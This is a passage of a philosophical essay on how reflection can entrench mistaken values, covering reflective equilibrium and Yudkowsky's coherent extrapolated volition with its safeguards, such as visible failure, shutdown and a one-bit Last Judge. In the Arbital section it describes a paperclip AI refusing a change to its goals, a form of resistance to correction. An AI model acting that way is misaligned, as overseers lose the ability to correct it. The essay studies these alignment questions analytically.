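The beings' reasoning is circular, but ours seems to be too. We trust past experience largely because doing so has worked in the past. *‘Self-Supporting’ Inductive Arguments* (published online in 2022) describes a tradition, going back to David Hume, that rejects this defence as circular. The philosopher Max Black tried to justify induction by induction anyway, and critics answered that an argument of the same form would justify the opposite rule.

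Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can examine her standards without using some of them, but thinks she should still examine them with all the intelligence she has and change any that turn out badly. He also thinks some circular justifications are better than others. Suppose a sheet of paper states that everything on it is true and that a helium atom weighs 20 grams. We have no plausible explanation of how the paper could have come to be right about helium, but we do have one of how brains came to be roughly right about the physical world, because natural selection would soon have eliminated animals that expected every regularity to fail.

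Some perverse standards can't be followed in full. For example, no agent could always consider a more complex theory more probable than a simpler one, because there is no limit to how complex a theory can be and the probabilities of rival theories can't add up to more than 1.

These replies are fairly convincing about induction but help much less with values. The valley could have flourished for centuries while its people walked past injured outsiders, and caring less about outsiders involves no mathematical error. Yudkowsky himself accepts that most minds generated at random would still be wrong after becoming coherent. He trusts ours because they evolved, but among Hedda's ancestors, evolution would have selected against misjudging a cliff much more reliably than against misjudging how much a stranger's pain matters.

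### What greater intelligence leaves alone

An agent can also be stable while reasoning normally. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, describes properties that can differ between agents even though each agent, on reflection, wants to keep its own. The standard example is what an agent ultimately wants. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can foresee that he would then kill people, and he doesn't want that. By the same reasoning, an AI that wants only to make paperclips would refuse a pill that made it care about human happiness, since it would then make fewer paperclips.

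According to the Arbital article, an AI that can rewrite itself will correct some faults and leave others. An AI that plays poker badly or doesn't understand general relativity has a reason to improve whatever its goals are, because understanding more usually helps it achieve them. But having the wrong goals isn't a fault by its own standards, so becoming more intelligent gives it no reason to change them. Arbital says the same of errors in the agent's theory of rational choice and in its prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. With some priors, an agent will hand over its money to anyone who promises a large enough reward, however absurd the promise, and may never see this as a problem.

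Lonnie has a reason to correct his mistake about the milk, because he wants to feel better. Hedda also has a reason to correct her mistake about the road, if she cares whether her arguments are true. But if all she has left is a brute preference for neighbours, learning more will only help her satisfy it.

Refusing a pill, as Gandhi does, differs from refusing to listen to an argument, though. The pill would change him without giving him a reason to change, whereas an argument would appeal to things he already believes or cares about. The paperclip AI has a single clear goal, so an argument about happiness has nothing else to appeal to, but most people have loyalties, sympathies and ideas about fairness that pull in different directions.

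One commenter on the Arbital article suggested avoiding the problem with an AI that treats its present settings as temporary and defers to what people would endorse on reflection. Its errors about value would then be more like errors about poker, which it has a reason to correct. The reply was that this might only move the problem elsewhere. If the designers have never thought about absurd promises, for example, the AI may form a picture of human judgement that works well in ordinary cases but fails in that one. A person can likewise treat her values as provisional and defer to someone wiser, but she still has to decide whom to defer to. Hedda would be no better off if she chose the elders.

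### When the order of the rules matters

Some kinds of revision give the same result in any order. Suppose a detective thinks the odds that the butler is guilty are 1 to 4. She then learns one fact that is three times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent, and a separate fact that is twice as likely. She multiplies the odds by three and by two, and they become 6 to 4 whichever fact she considers first. Reflection on values would also give the same result in any order if the agent knew how much each consideration should count and only had to add them up.

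Suppose Hedda believes that outsiders' pain counts for less, but has a weak feeling that a pedlar, who was an outsider, was treated cruelly. She has two rules for revising her views. The tidying rule is to give up any weak feeling that her principles can't explain, and the cruelty rule is to give up any principle that seems even faintly cruel in a case she remembers. Both sound sensible, but the result depends on which she applies first. If she starts with the tidying rule, she discards her feeling about the pedlar. When she then checks her principles for cruelty, she finds none, because that feeling was the only thing that made her treatment of outsiders seem cruel. If she starts with the cruelty rule, the memory of the pedlar leads her to give up the principle that outsiders' pain counts for less. Her new principles explain the feeling, so she has no reason to discard it.

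Either way, she ends with views that satisfy both rules, so both results are fixed points. She can't discover that the order made the difference by checking her final views against the rules. The effect can grow if she also has rules for revising her rules, because an early accident may then change how she handles everything that follows. The early stages of anyone's reflection are likely to be like this, because that is when they have settled least about how to reflect.

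Dependence on order isn't enough to make a trap, because an accident can lead someone to value something worthwhile, as with love of a home town. A person can also redo the early steps of a muddled beginning if she later understands reflection better. But she must still have access to what she discarded, or at least a record of why she discarded it, and be willing to reconsider it. The second Hedda remembers the pedlar well, but she no longer thinks she can learn anything from the memory.

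### How many standards have to fail?

The beings who expect every regularity to fail are thoroughly trapped because one rule governs everything they believe. Real people have many standards and can use one to find a fault in another. Yudkowsky uses the example of people who lose their faith while reasoning from within it. They may notice that the prayers of very good people go unanswered, that the creation story makes little sense even on its own terms, or that God speaks to them in their hearts but can't tell them the hundredth digit of pi. Their religion hasn't taken away their ability to see these things, though Yudkowsky warns that it may have discouraged them from applying that ability to the religion itself.

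These cases show that people can get out of a self-supporting system from the inside, but not how often they do, because the cases include only people who left.

Hedda has at least four things that might correct her: her interest in facts, her dislike of inconsistency, her sympathy and her respect for people who disagree with her. Suppose each has a one in four chance of failing to correct her over a lifetime. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 1/256, which would make full traps rare. But suppose she has a one in ten chance of adopting a rule that disables all four at once, and that without such a rule each fails independently with probability one in six. Each still has a one in four chance of failing overall, but the chance that all four fail rises to slightly more than one in ten.

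The rules most likely to produce a trap are therefore those that affect many standards at once, such as rules about whom to believe and which feelings count as evidence. If Hedda held a mistaken opinion about inheritance or promises, she could usually correct it by drawing on the rest of her outlook. But her rule about interested parties keeps her from learning who built the road, from hearing that she treats neighbours and outsiders inconsistently, and from taking her critics seriously. Avoiding outsiders can also help the error persist.

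Reflection may also weaken this protection as it proceeds. Its purpose is to make a person's standards fit together, and each time she resolves a conflict between them, she may also remove something that could have exposed a mistake. In the earlier model, the chance of recovering a lost value would then fall over time. Suppose it is 0.002 in the first round after the loss and shrinks by 1% each round after that. It never reaches zero, but the agent has only about an 18% chance of ever recovering the value.

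One reader of Armstrong's essay wondered whether people should give up on convergence and learn to live well with values that don't quite fit together. That would leave more ways to recover from an error, but someone who had reached the right answer could never be sure of keeping it.

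## Does reflective equilibrium correct bad starting points?

Reflective equilibrium involves trying to make one's opinions fit together, and a good fit can hide a mistake. Defenders reply that the method requires more than fit, and that anyone who follows it properly will come under pressure to give up their worst opinions. Brandt thought this pressure was weak and that the method seemed to amount to "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Who is right depends partly on which version of the method one uses.

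### Narrow and wide equilibrium

Suppose Hedda begins with four considered judgements. She should carry an injured neighbour home, she may leave an injured outsider for someone else to find, she must return a borrowed plough, and she must not cheat anyone at market, wherever they come from. She looks for a principle that explains these and tries "we owe things only to people who share the valley's work". This fits the first three judgements, but it would allow her to cheat outsiders. So she decides that the principle covers only help and favours, and that she owes honesty to everyone. Then she thinks of a neighbour's baby, who has never done any work, and extends the principle to the children of people who share the work.

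Once Hedda's principles and judgements agree, she has reached narrow reflective equilibrium, a version Rawls described without recommending. It removes inconsistencies from what a person already thinks. Hedda's view of outsiders is consistent with her other views, so nothing in the process so far has challenged it.

Even the narrow version requires principles that explain a person's judgements and help her with new cases. A bare list of Hedda's judgements would agree with them perfectly but do neither. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, point out that without a demand for systematic principles, anyone with coherent opinions could reach equilibrium by declaring those opinions to be her theory. They think that goals such as simplicity and broad scope must guide the process along with coherence. These goals give a person a reason to revise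 opinions that don't contradict one another.

Rawls preferred wide reflective equilibrium, which Norman Daniels developed further in a 1979 paper. This method also requires Hedda to consider principles that don't initially appeal to her, and the arguments for and against them. She might read a utilitarian who holds that equal pains count equally, and then some critics of utilitarianism. She may revise any judgement, even those she feels surest about. Ideally she would consider every principle that could plausibly fit her judgements and every relevant argument. Rawls doubted that anyone could do this, and he compared his own theory with a few familiar rivals instead.

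She must also consider her background theories, meaning her beliefs about psychology, economics, the nature of persons and anything else that bears on the question. A finding in physiology can therefore count against a moral principle, and so can a theory about moral judgement itself, such as the theory that people tend to find excuses for customs that benefit them.

Another resource is what Daniels calls a justificatory device, such as Rawls's original position, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. If Hedda imagines choosing a rule about injured travellers without knowing which side of the pass she will be born on, she has a strong reason to choose one that protects outsiders. But according to Knight, such a device is useful only if it fits the person's own judgements. Hedda could object that only valley people should choose the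 valley's rules, and imagine them choosing without knowing which valley family they will belong to, in which case none of them would need to worry about being an outsider.

Daniels added the condition that background theories need some support of their own, so that they don't merely repeat the judgements they should be testing. Suppose Hedda defends her principle by saying that outsiders don't suffer much. She believes this because the valley's treatment of them would otherwise be monstrous, and she is sure it isn't. Her belief therefore adds no support to her principle. Michael DePaul thought the condition was unnecessary, because someone who invents background beliefs to suit her moral judgements isn't following the method. That is true of deliberate invention, but Hedda could reason this way for years without noticing.

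### Can coherence make a belief credible?

Brandt's main objection applies to both versions. It has three premises:

1. The method starts from what a person already believes with some confidence.
2. Believing something confidently doesn't make it credible.
3. Fitting beliefs together can't make them credible if none of them had any credibility to begin with.

If all three are true, a person could complete the method and reach a consistent set of moral views, yet have no good reason to believe any of them.

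Some of the method's supporters accept the third premise. Beisbart and Brun find it in work from the early 1950s by Goodman and Israel Scheffler, who held that coherence can increase the credibility that beliefs already have but can't create it from nothing. To see why, suppose ten witnesses answer a yes-or-no question about which we have no prior opinion, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. If all ten say yes, the odds that they are right are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, even though each answer alone is weak evidence. If each has only a 50% chance of being right, their agreement is no evidence either way. If each has a 40% chance and they all agree, the odds are about 58 to 1 that they are wrong.

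Elgin builds this idea into her version of reflective equilibrium, which requires at least some of the beliefs in the final state to have some credibility of their own, though never enough to justify them without support from the rest. This answers the charge that the method creates justification out of nothing. But critics can still ask why we should expect the beliefs Hedda happens to start with to have the credibility that Elgin requires.

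Beisbart and Brun give two answers. First, they say that beliefs need to be credible only in the final state, and that a person's background theories can remove bad ones along the way. If Hedda learns that memories of childhood are often unreliable, she can give less weight to judgements that depend on them. Second, they say that people usually rely on beliefs they take to be credible, and that normal people's sense of what is credible is reasonably accurate. They add that everyone except a sceptic about justification has to assume something like this.

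I think this reply is fair for most of Hedda's beliefs. She is probably right about ploughs, promises and the danger of thin ice. But she can be fairly reliable overall and still be badly wrong about one subject, especially if she learned everything about it from the same people. In the witness example, if nine of the witnesses copied the tenth, their agreement adds nothing and the chance that they are right is still 60%. Hedda may have dozens of judgements about outsiders that support one another, but if they all come from the same childhood lessons, they are closer to one witness than to dozens. If those lessons were worse than chance, the agreement among her judgements would be misleading however many she had.

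The method allows her to notice this. Beisbart and Brun accept that a person could discount all of her specific moral convictions because she has become more strongly committed to the idea that they result from prejudice and upbringing. But she has to form that stronger commitment first.

Philosophers disagree about how much Hedda may change her beliefs. Elgin wants the final beliefs to remain tethered to the initial ones, while Baumberger and Brun require them to respect the initial ones. Without a limit of this kind, Hedda could choose any theory she liked and replace all her judgements to match it. Beisbart and Brun prefer a fairly loose limit, under which she may revise as much as she likes provided she doesn't change the subject. For example, someone who denies that promises have any force hardly has a theory of promises. DePaul goes further and allows for something like a moral conversion,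 in which a person reads Marx or Nietzsche and comes away with a different outlook.

The looser limits are an improvement for Hedda because they let her abandon the valley's view completely, since a theory on which everyone's pain counts equally is still a theory about how much pain matters. But they give her no guidance on which view to adopt, and someone who began with decent views could abandon them just as completely.

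### The gambler who is waiting for black

Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett sharpened the objection in 1980 with an example in which we know the right answer. A gambler who sees a roulette wheel come up red five times and concludes that black is now more likely commits the gambler's fallacy. On a wheel with 18 red numbers, 18 black ones and a zero, the chance of black is 18 in 37 whatever came up before. Stich and Nisbett argued that some people's beliefs may lead them to adopt a principle that permits the inference. The gambler's principle and his judgements about particular bets would then support each other. If mutual support were enough for justification, his inference would be justified. Since it clearly isn't, they concluded that mutual support is not enough.

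Elgin answers by appealing to probability theory as a background theory. It is relevant to what the gambler is doing, and a person who accepts it can't also accept his principle. The objection may therefore succeed against narrow equilibrium but fail against wide equilibrium. Beisbart and Brun observe that many people who once found the gambler's fallacy attractive have corrected themselves in response to this sort of conflict.

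Stich later complained that even wide equilibrium doesn't rule out "some quite daffy inferential rule". Beisbart and Brun think he asks too much of a theory of justification, which can't guarantee a sensible result from every input. They also think a belief may be justified for one person, given what she has to go on, even if others know it is false.

McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, raises a more practical problem. Someone who commits the gambler's fallacy may reject a good argument against it and accept a bad argument for it. McPherson recalls losing money as a teenager over the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle whose correct odds seem wrong to many people. He refused to believe a friend's clear explanation, and the friend goaded him into a bet. If the final state depends on what a person would be disposed to accept, an excellent background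 theory helps only those disposed to accept it.

Unlike Hedda, the gambler can test his belief by counting. If he records what follows each run of five reds, he will find after a few hundred runs that black comes up a little less than half the time. He would learn little from his losses alone, because on a fair wheel, betting on black after five reds is no worse than betting on it at any other time. But with the record, he can check the background theory, probability theory, himself.

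Hedda can check facts such as who built the road or how pain travels along nerves, but she can't work out how much outsiders' pain matters by keeping a tally. The background theories that correct her on that would have to be moral theories, or theories about which moral judgements to trust, and these are open to the same question about credibility as the judgements they are supposed to correct.

### Calm and confident killers

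Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) give a more extreme example than the gambler. They imagine a person whose considered judgement is that killing at random is morally required. He is calm, has no doubts and stands to gain nothing, so his judgement meets Rawls's conditions. If his other beliefs and principles support it, he can be in reflective equilibrium. But his judgement is plainly unreasonable, so reflective equilibrium doesn't seem to be enough to make a view reasonable.

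Rawls's conditions can't exclude this judgement because they concern how someone makes a judgement, not its content. Kelly and McGrath consider a stricter filter that would admit only judgements the person is justified in holding. Most supporters of the method reject this filter because applying it would require knowing at the start which judgements are justified, which is most of what the method was supposed to establish.

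The existing filters can also exclude judgements that matter. An outsider lying by the road with a broken leg is upset and frightened, and would gain from Hedda's help. If the outsider uses the method herself, Rawls's conditions allow her to set aside her own judgement that Hedda ought to stop. McPherson, following Kelly and McGrath, objects that the rule about personal gain implausibly requires us to discount what oppressed people think about oppression. The second Hedda didn't go far beyond what Rawls wrote when she extended this rule to outsiders' testimony.

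Terence Edward thinks the filters offer more protection than Kelly and McGrath realise. In *Against evil reflective equilibrium* (2022), he imagines someone who believes that anyone in a crowded place is morally required to kill a few random people. If this person uses reflective equilibrium, he presumably thinks that people ought to use it. He also accepts that they should set aside judgements made while upset or frightened. But if people followed his principle, they would usually be too frightened to make the calm judgements the method requires. His commitment to the method therefore gives him a reason to give up the principle.

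This argument is clever, and I think it works against some principles, but it excludes evil principles only where they interfere with calm reflection. Edward asks in a footnote whether evil principles for very unusual situations could still get in. More ordinary ones could too. A principle that let its beneficiaries live in peace while other people suffered out of sight would easily pass the test. The valley's treatment of outsiders, for example, frightens nobody in the valley, so Hedda can reflect comfortably by the fire.

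The random killer may have trouble for a different reason. He presumably has friends he would hate to lose, thinks some people deserve gratitude, and objects when someone hurts him for no reason. His principle conflicts with nearly all of this, which gives the method many reasons to revise it. Kelly and McGrath can stipulate these other attitudes away, but the result is someone very unlike a real person. Hedda's discount is much easier to combine with ordinary morality. She can be honest, generous to her neighbours and kind to animals without any of this conflicting with it. So I expect the method to be better at removing a monstrous opinion from an otherwise normal person than at removing a common prejudice.

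Beisbart and Brun add that bad input may prevent a person from ever reaching equilibrium, in which case the method doesn't justify her remaining errors. Knight compares someone who starts and ends with unreasonable views to a scientist whose commitment to creationism makes his findings unreasonable, even though he seems to follow scientific procedure. We don't usually blame the procedure for such findings.

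These replies defend reflective equilibrium as an account of justification, but they don't show that it would correct the killer. Beisbart and Brun say explicitly that justification doesn't guarantee truth. The second Hedda could be justified in her beliefs, given everything she has to go on, and still be trapped in error.

### How much guidance is left?

Several of these replies rely on something other than the method to solve the hardest part of the problem. Probability theory corrects the gambler's beliefs, a theory about memory or prejudice corrects Hedda's, and the credibility of the final beliefs comes from something other than their coherence. McPherson argues that once we have made all the necessary repairs, the method is nearly uninformative.

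McPherson thinks people look for a method in ethics because they disagree about how to reason, for instance about whether to trust principles that sound plausible in general or judgements about strange imaginary cases. Wide equilibrium requires people to consider every reasonable argument, including arguments about these disputes. Joshua Greene has used psychological research to argue that our judgements about duties and rights are largely rationalisations after the fact. McPherson thinks Greene's argument fails but is reasonable enough that the method has to consider it. Anyone who accepted it would have to discard many of the considered judgements the method told them to start from. The method therefore has to consider the dispute but does not help settle it.

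One repair would be to require people to have reasonable starting judgements and to revise them in reasonable ways. This excludes the random killer, the gambler and the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. McPherson calls this version "the hollow shell of a method". Nearly everyone already agrees that we should reason reasonably, but they disagree about what that involves.

T. M. Scanlon accepts much of the charge. He thinks that in wide equilibrium, judgements and principles of every kind compete for our acceptance on equal terms. But he thinks the method still rules out treating one class of judgements as justified from the start, or leaving out a whole class of considered judgements. If the valley's elders told Hedda that their teachings about outsiders were beyond question, following the method would mean rejecting that claim.

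Beisbart and Brun offer a comparison with reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Reliabilists don't have to list the reliable processes. We learn whether eyesight and memory are reliable by studying them, and it would be foolish to build the answers into a general theory of justification. This seems to me a good defence of the theory, but Hedda needs the list, because she wants to know whether to trust the outsiders, the elders or her faint feeling about the pedlar. If she follows the method, she has to decide by using her best theory of whom to trust.

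McPherson considers one more defence of reflective equilibrium. He imagines a woman called Hapless, who is confident that suffering doesn't matter if it will happen on a future Tuesday. She could make her views more coherent and better informed by her own standards, or she could switch to more sensible views for no reason she can recognise. To her, the first change would look rational and the second would look like an alarming conversion. Perhaps reflective equilibrium describes the kind of rationality that the first change has and the second lacks.

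McPherson replies that this kind of rationality doesn't always favour the method. Someone might sincerely trust his moral judgements most when they are unstable and he is likely to be biased. By his own standards, he should then avoid calm reflection. McPherson also thinks ethics is a public project, like science, in which researchers are entitled to ignore cranks however consistent they are. That would let the rest of us dismiss Hapless, but it would help less in the valley, where everyone holds the same view of outsiders and the first Hedda is the person most likely to be dismissed as a crank.

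### A small model of the process

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) gives a formal model of the method. The model scores a person's commitments and theory together on three measures. Account is how well the theory fits her present commitments. Systematicity is how much the theory covers with few principles. Faithfulness is how far her present commitments preserve the ones she began with. She adjusts her theory to her commitments, then her commitments to her theory, and repeats these steps until she reaches a fixed point, where neither changes.

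A simplified version with invented numbers shows what can happen. Suppose Hedda considers ten cases in which helping an outsider would cost her something, and she has an initial judgement about each. She has two theories to choose from. The equal view counts everyone's pain equally and the discount view counts outsiders' pain for less, and they disagree about all ten cases. Let A be the share of her present judgements that fit the theory, and F the share of her original judgements that she still holds. Let S be 1 for the equal view and 0.8 for the discount view, which needs an extra rule about who counts as an outsider. The overall score is

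0.5A + 0.3S + 0.2F.

Suppose six of her original judgements favour the discount. When she chooses a theory, only A and S matter, because her judgements haven't changed yet. The discount view gets 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.54, and the equal view gets 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.50, so she adopts the discount view. Four of her judgements don't fit it. Changing each one adds 0.05 for account and subtracts 0.02 for faithfulness, so she changes all four. Her theory now fits her judgements perfectly, and she stops.

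Other starting points give these results:

| Original judgements favouring the discount | View she adopts | Her final score | Score if she had adopted the other view and revised her judgements to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Equal | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 5 | Equal | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 6 | Discount | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 7 | Discount | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 9 | Discount | 0.92 | 0.82 |

If the equal view is correct, the method does rather well in the first two rows. Hedda can begin with half of her judgements mistaken and end with none mistaken, so the method does more than reshuffle them. Beisbart and Brun, citing a formal analysis by Andreas Freivogel (2023), think critics underestimate how much the method revises and so exaggerate how far the result depends on the starting point. In this example, every starting point with five mistakes or fewer leads to the correct view. But those with six or more all lead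 to the same mistaken view, so the process can make people agree without making them right.

In the row with six mistakes, Hedda is at a fixed point that is not the best available state. She would do better with the equal view by the method's own scoring, but she can get there only by changing her theory and her judgements together. Once she has revised all ten judgements to fit the discount view, the equal view fits none of them, so switching theories alone would lower her score for account and systematicity from 0.74 to 0.30.

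A person with unlimited time could try every order of revision and compare the results. Beisbart and Brun accept that real people can't do this and that nobody can give general rules for which order will turn out best. McPherson makes a similar point with chess. A perfect player could examine every possible continuation, but an average player who tried to copy her would play much worse than usual. In experiments, even professional philosophers have judged cases differently depending on the order in which they saw them.

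A wider search would save Hedda from the discount view only in the row with six mistakes. With seven or more, the discount view scores higher, so she would choose it even after comparing both end points, and the search would make her more confident in that choice.

Putting more weight on simplicity wouldn't reliably help either. Simplicity favours the equal view in the example, but that depends on the alternatives. Suppose Hedda thinks of a third theory, on which outsiders' pain doesn't count at all. It gives the same verdicts as the discount view in these ten cases and is simpler than a theory of partial discounts, so we can give it an S of 1. Starting from six mistakes, it scores 0.60 at the first step and beats both other theories. Hedda started by giving outsiders' pain too little weight, and her preference for a simple theory has led her to give it none.

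Beisbart and Brun acknowledge that goals like simplicity may compete with accuracy. They think reflective equilibrium provides the kind of justification suited to understanding a subject through a theory, and they allow that people may sometimes prefer an easily applied moral principle to a more accurate one. That may be sensible for a theorist, but someone who wants to know whether she has treated the outsiders badly would probably want accuracy to take priority.

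### When background theories help

The model so far is narrow, apart from giving Hedda a choice of theories, because nothing she knows about the world affects her judgements. Suppose she again begins with six judgements that favour the discount, but two of them depend on the belief that outsiders feel less pain. She reads about nerves, learns that this is false and drops those two. Her eight remaining judgements are split evenly between the two views. The equal view scores 0.55 and the discount view 0.49, so she adopts the equal view. She then drops the other four judgements that favoured the discount because they no longer fit her theory, so correcting one factual belief has removed all six bad judgements.

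Suppose she begins with five judgements on each side, which would have led her to the equal view. Three of the five judgements against the discount came from talking to outsiders, and she believes that nobody should trust interested parties. She drops those three, which leaves five judgements for the discount and two against. The discount view now scores 0.60 and the equal view 0.44. After she revises the remaining two, her overall score is 0.88, compared with 0.86 for the equal view, so by the method's standards she has reached the better state.

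In both cases Hedda used a background theory to decide which judgements to keep, as wide equilibrium recommends. The belief about nerves was true and had nothing to do with the valley's morals. Her rule about interested parties sounds sensible, but it removed the judgements that could have corrected her. Daniels's demand for independent support might catch this if she asked why she believes the rule and found that she had applied it only to outsiders. But if she learned the rule from a lifetime of dealing with dishonest merchants, it has independent support and meets the demand.

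Some philosophers have tried to improve the inputs by collecting judgements from other people. In a study of social disadvantage, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de Shalit interviewed people about their theory and revised it in response. Suppose Hedda begins with seven mistakes out of ten and adds the judgements of four outsiders to her own. She then has seven judgements on each side and adopts the equal view. As the table shows, without them she would have ended with the discount view and had no better state to find. But she has to count them at the start, because once she has settled on the discount view, all ten of her own judgements support it and outnumber the four new ones.

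The method therefore works best against errors that conflict with many other judgements or rest on a checkable fact. If Hedda had also believed that helping left-handed people was unlucky, that belief would have clashed with most of what she thinks about helping, and no decent theory would have supported it. Her view of outsiders is harder to remove. She learned it along with many other judgements, it rarely conflicts with the rest of her morality, and her rule about testimony excludes most of the evidence against it. Wide reflective equilibrium gives her better tools than narrow, but she applies them by standards she learned in the valley.

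## What safeguards does coherent extrapolated volition contain, and where do they fail?

Yudkowsky wrote precautions into coherent extrapolated volition because a very powerful AI would carry out the result of the reflection everywhere, perhaps permanently. If Hedda reflects badly, the harm stays near the valley and somebody may change her mind later. Yudkowsky also warned that he was still working out the details and might scrap the idea within a year.

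### The definition, clause by clause

Under the proposal, an AI would model the minds of everyone now alive and work out how their wishes would develop under better conditions. Yudkowsky calls this procedure the "dynamic".

Four clauses of Yudkowsky's definition describe the better conditions. "Knew more" supplies missing facts, as with Fred and the diamond. "Thought faster" also covers thinking better. For example, someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate contraption might prefer a simpler method after another week's thought. "Were more the people we wished we were" lets a person's ideals count against desires she disowns. "Had grown up farther together" means that the AI models people influencing one another, because nobody grows up alone and Yudkowsky thinks company can make people kinder.

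The other clauses govern how the AI uses the results. It leaves people's options open where their future depends on decisions they haven't made. It acts only where their wishes reinforce each other instead of cancelling out. This differs from taking a vote, because a strong, settled preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%. People's own views determine which of their desires count, so the AI would ask whether Fred wants his hatred included before asking what Fred wants. Their extrapolated wishes may also change the procedure itself.

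That last power matters most for traps. Yudkowsky wants programmers to write an "initial dynamic" that is just good enough to work out what procedure people would prefer, because he doesn't expect them to find the right one at the first attempt. The AI then adopts the preferred procedure and can use it to ask the same question again, repeating this until the procedure stops changing. The resulting procedure might not involve extrapolating anyone's volition.

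The programmers have to start from something definite, because asking what people would mean by "wise" if they were wiser would be circular. The programmers can instead ask what people would mean by "wise" if they knew more and thought faster, and then put the question to those extrapolated people. This is the repeated revision R(V) described earlier.

Yudkowsky concedes that different acceptable starting definitions may lead to different "self-consistent attractors", or fixed points. The AI might survey these to see whether one stands out as best. If several remain, each the best by its own criterion, he is content with any of them, as long as people end up with "a Nice Place to Live". He adds that an incidental event, such as a bird singing outside the programmers' window, could also change the outcome.

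This is reasonable if all the end points are good. Many different futures would delight people, so missing the single best one would be no great loss. But a trap can also be best by its own criterion. Judging whether an end point is good therefore requires a separate standard, and Yudkowsky's remaining safeguards are partly attempts to supply one.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. He calls them ad hoc and expects better theory to replace them.

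Spread is unpredictability in what a person would want. If the best available prediction is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, there is spread in your extrapolated wish. Muddle is self-contradiction. You are muddled if you would reject the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. Fred is muddled if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, yet would be indignant to find box A empty.

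Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible, which is different from finding it outrageous. Hedda is a short distance from accepting that outsiders feel pain as sharply as her neighbours do, and probably a medium distance from accepting that their pain counts equally.

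The further the AI extrapolates, the less people today can check the result, so Yudkowsky wanted more distant extrapolated wishes to carry less authority. He wanted commands to lose much more authority than prohibitions. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can follow. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes.

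A mistaken prohibition usually leaves more room to recover than a mistaken command. Forbidding one of a thousand possible futures leaves 999 to choose from, whereas commanding one rules out all the others. A distant self can therefore be wrong about a prohibition and do fairly little harm.

One reader of an Arbital article on CEV raised a case drawing on one of Sobel's objections to ideal advisers. An adviser far more advanced than his original self might find the original's life so poor by comparison that he recommends death. The reader proposed giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that the original could acquire with enough time and resources. Yudkowsky's rule also offers some protection, since the adviser is far removed from the original and his recommendation is drastic and irreversible.

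The rule helps less when the wrong is a failure to act. A distant self could forbid slavery, but the valley's main fault is that its people walk past injured outsiders. To correct that, they would have to send help over the pass repeatedly, which would be a burden. A Hedda who saw this after long reflection would be asking for a specific change, and her distance from the present Hedda would count heavily against her.

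### Failing visibly, anticipating regret and asking a judge

When spread and muddle are too high, the AI must leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wants the project to fail visibly and without hurting anyone.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, applies this selectively. People disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should leave toppings alone, but it can still protect people from another AI that would turn them into paperclips. If people's extrapolated volitions didn't agree even on preventing that, the designers should suspect that they defined extrapolation badly. The article also advises against giving CEV to the first very capable AI anyone builds, because a limited task would be safer.

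The AI would also look for things people will predictably regret. In Yudkowsky's words, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." His example is slavery, which many people once regarded as normal, and he wonders whether present customs such as keeping chimpanzees in cages or sending children to school will look as bad. He had not solved the problem that the AI's actions help determine what people will later regret.

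A final possible safeguard is a Last Judge, a person known for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acts irrevocably and return a single bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. The restriction to one bit keeps the judge from redesigning the future to suit himself. Yudkowsky was unsure whether a full theory would require such a judge, though he thought nobody should start the AI until it had proved better than its programmers at checking its own work. There are ways to test that for engineering faults, but it is much harder to see how anyone could test it on a question like how much outsiders' pain matters.

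While finishing the essay, Yudkowsky stopped treating the extra weight for prohibitions as a fixed part of the design. He decided that he had confused a procedure for discovering what people want with a set of rules for a pleasant society. Rules that demand wide agreement before anything changes may suit a society, but in an initial dynamic they could make a poor procedure almost impossible to replace. He was especially worried about requiring compromise on everything, because people would then have to compromise even on whether to drop that requirement. So he demoted the influence rules to something that extrapolated people might choose for themselves, or that the initial dynamic might include if they didn't obstruct later improvements.

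In the earlier model of lost values, requiring wide agreement would make a value harder to drop by mistake but also harder to recover, so it might not shorten the time the value is missing. Yudkowsky's change of mind makes sense on this view, but a badly mistaken majority would then meet less resistance when it rewrote the procedure.

### An error that everyone shares

CEV handles Hedda's prejudice better than her private reflection did, because it extrapolates outsiders as well. Her rule about interested parties may lead her to ignore what outsiders tell her, but CEV still counts their wish for help, which is strong and unmuddled.

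Yudkowsky argues for including everyone without assuming that the programmers already value everyone. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely fear making a mistake, and asks what advice they would give to an atheist building the same machine. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. They would instead tell him to distrust his present opinions, extrapolate further and include the whole world, and they should then follow that advice themselves. Similarly, if the valley's people were building the AI, they could ask what they would want outsiders to do in the same position, and they would want the valley included.

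He also expects kindness to add up across people and hatred to cancel out. Catholics and Protestants in Belfast who hate each other push the result in opposite directions, while people who wish everyone well all push it the same way. But hatreds cancel only when the AI also extrapolates the people who are hated. If everyone it extrapolates looks down on a group it leaves out, their contempt adds up too.

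Animals are one such group. Arbital's article on coherent extrapolated volition leaves them out of the extrapolation, partly because their extrapolated wishes might be very strange, and relies on humans to protect them. According to the article, most people would gain little from hurting animals, so a minority who cared strongly could prevent it. That seems plausible as long as the minority exists, but there would be no such minority if every human gave animals' pain too little weight, as the valley's people do with outsiders' pain.

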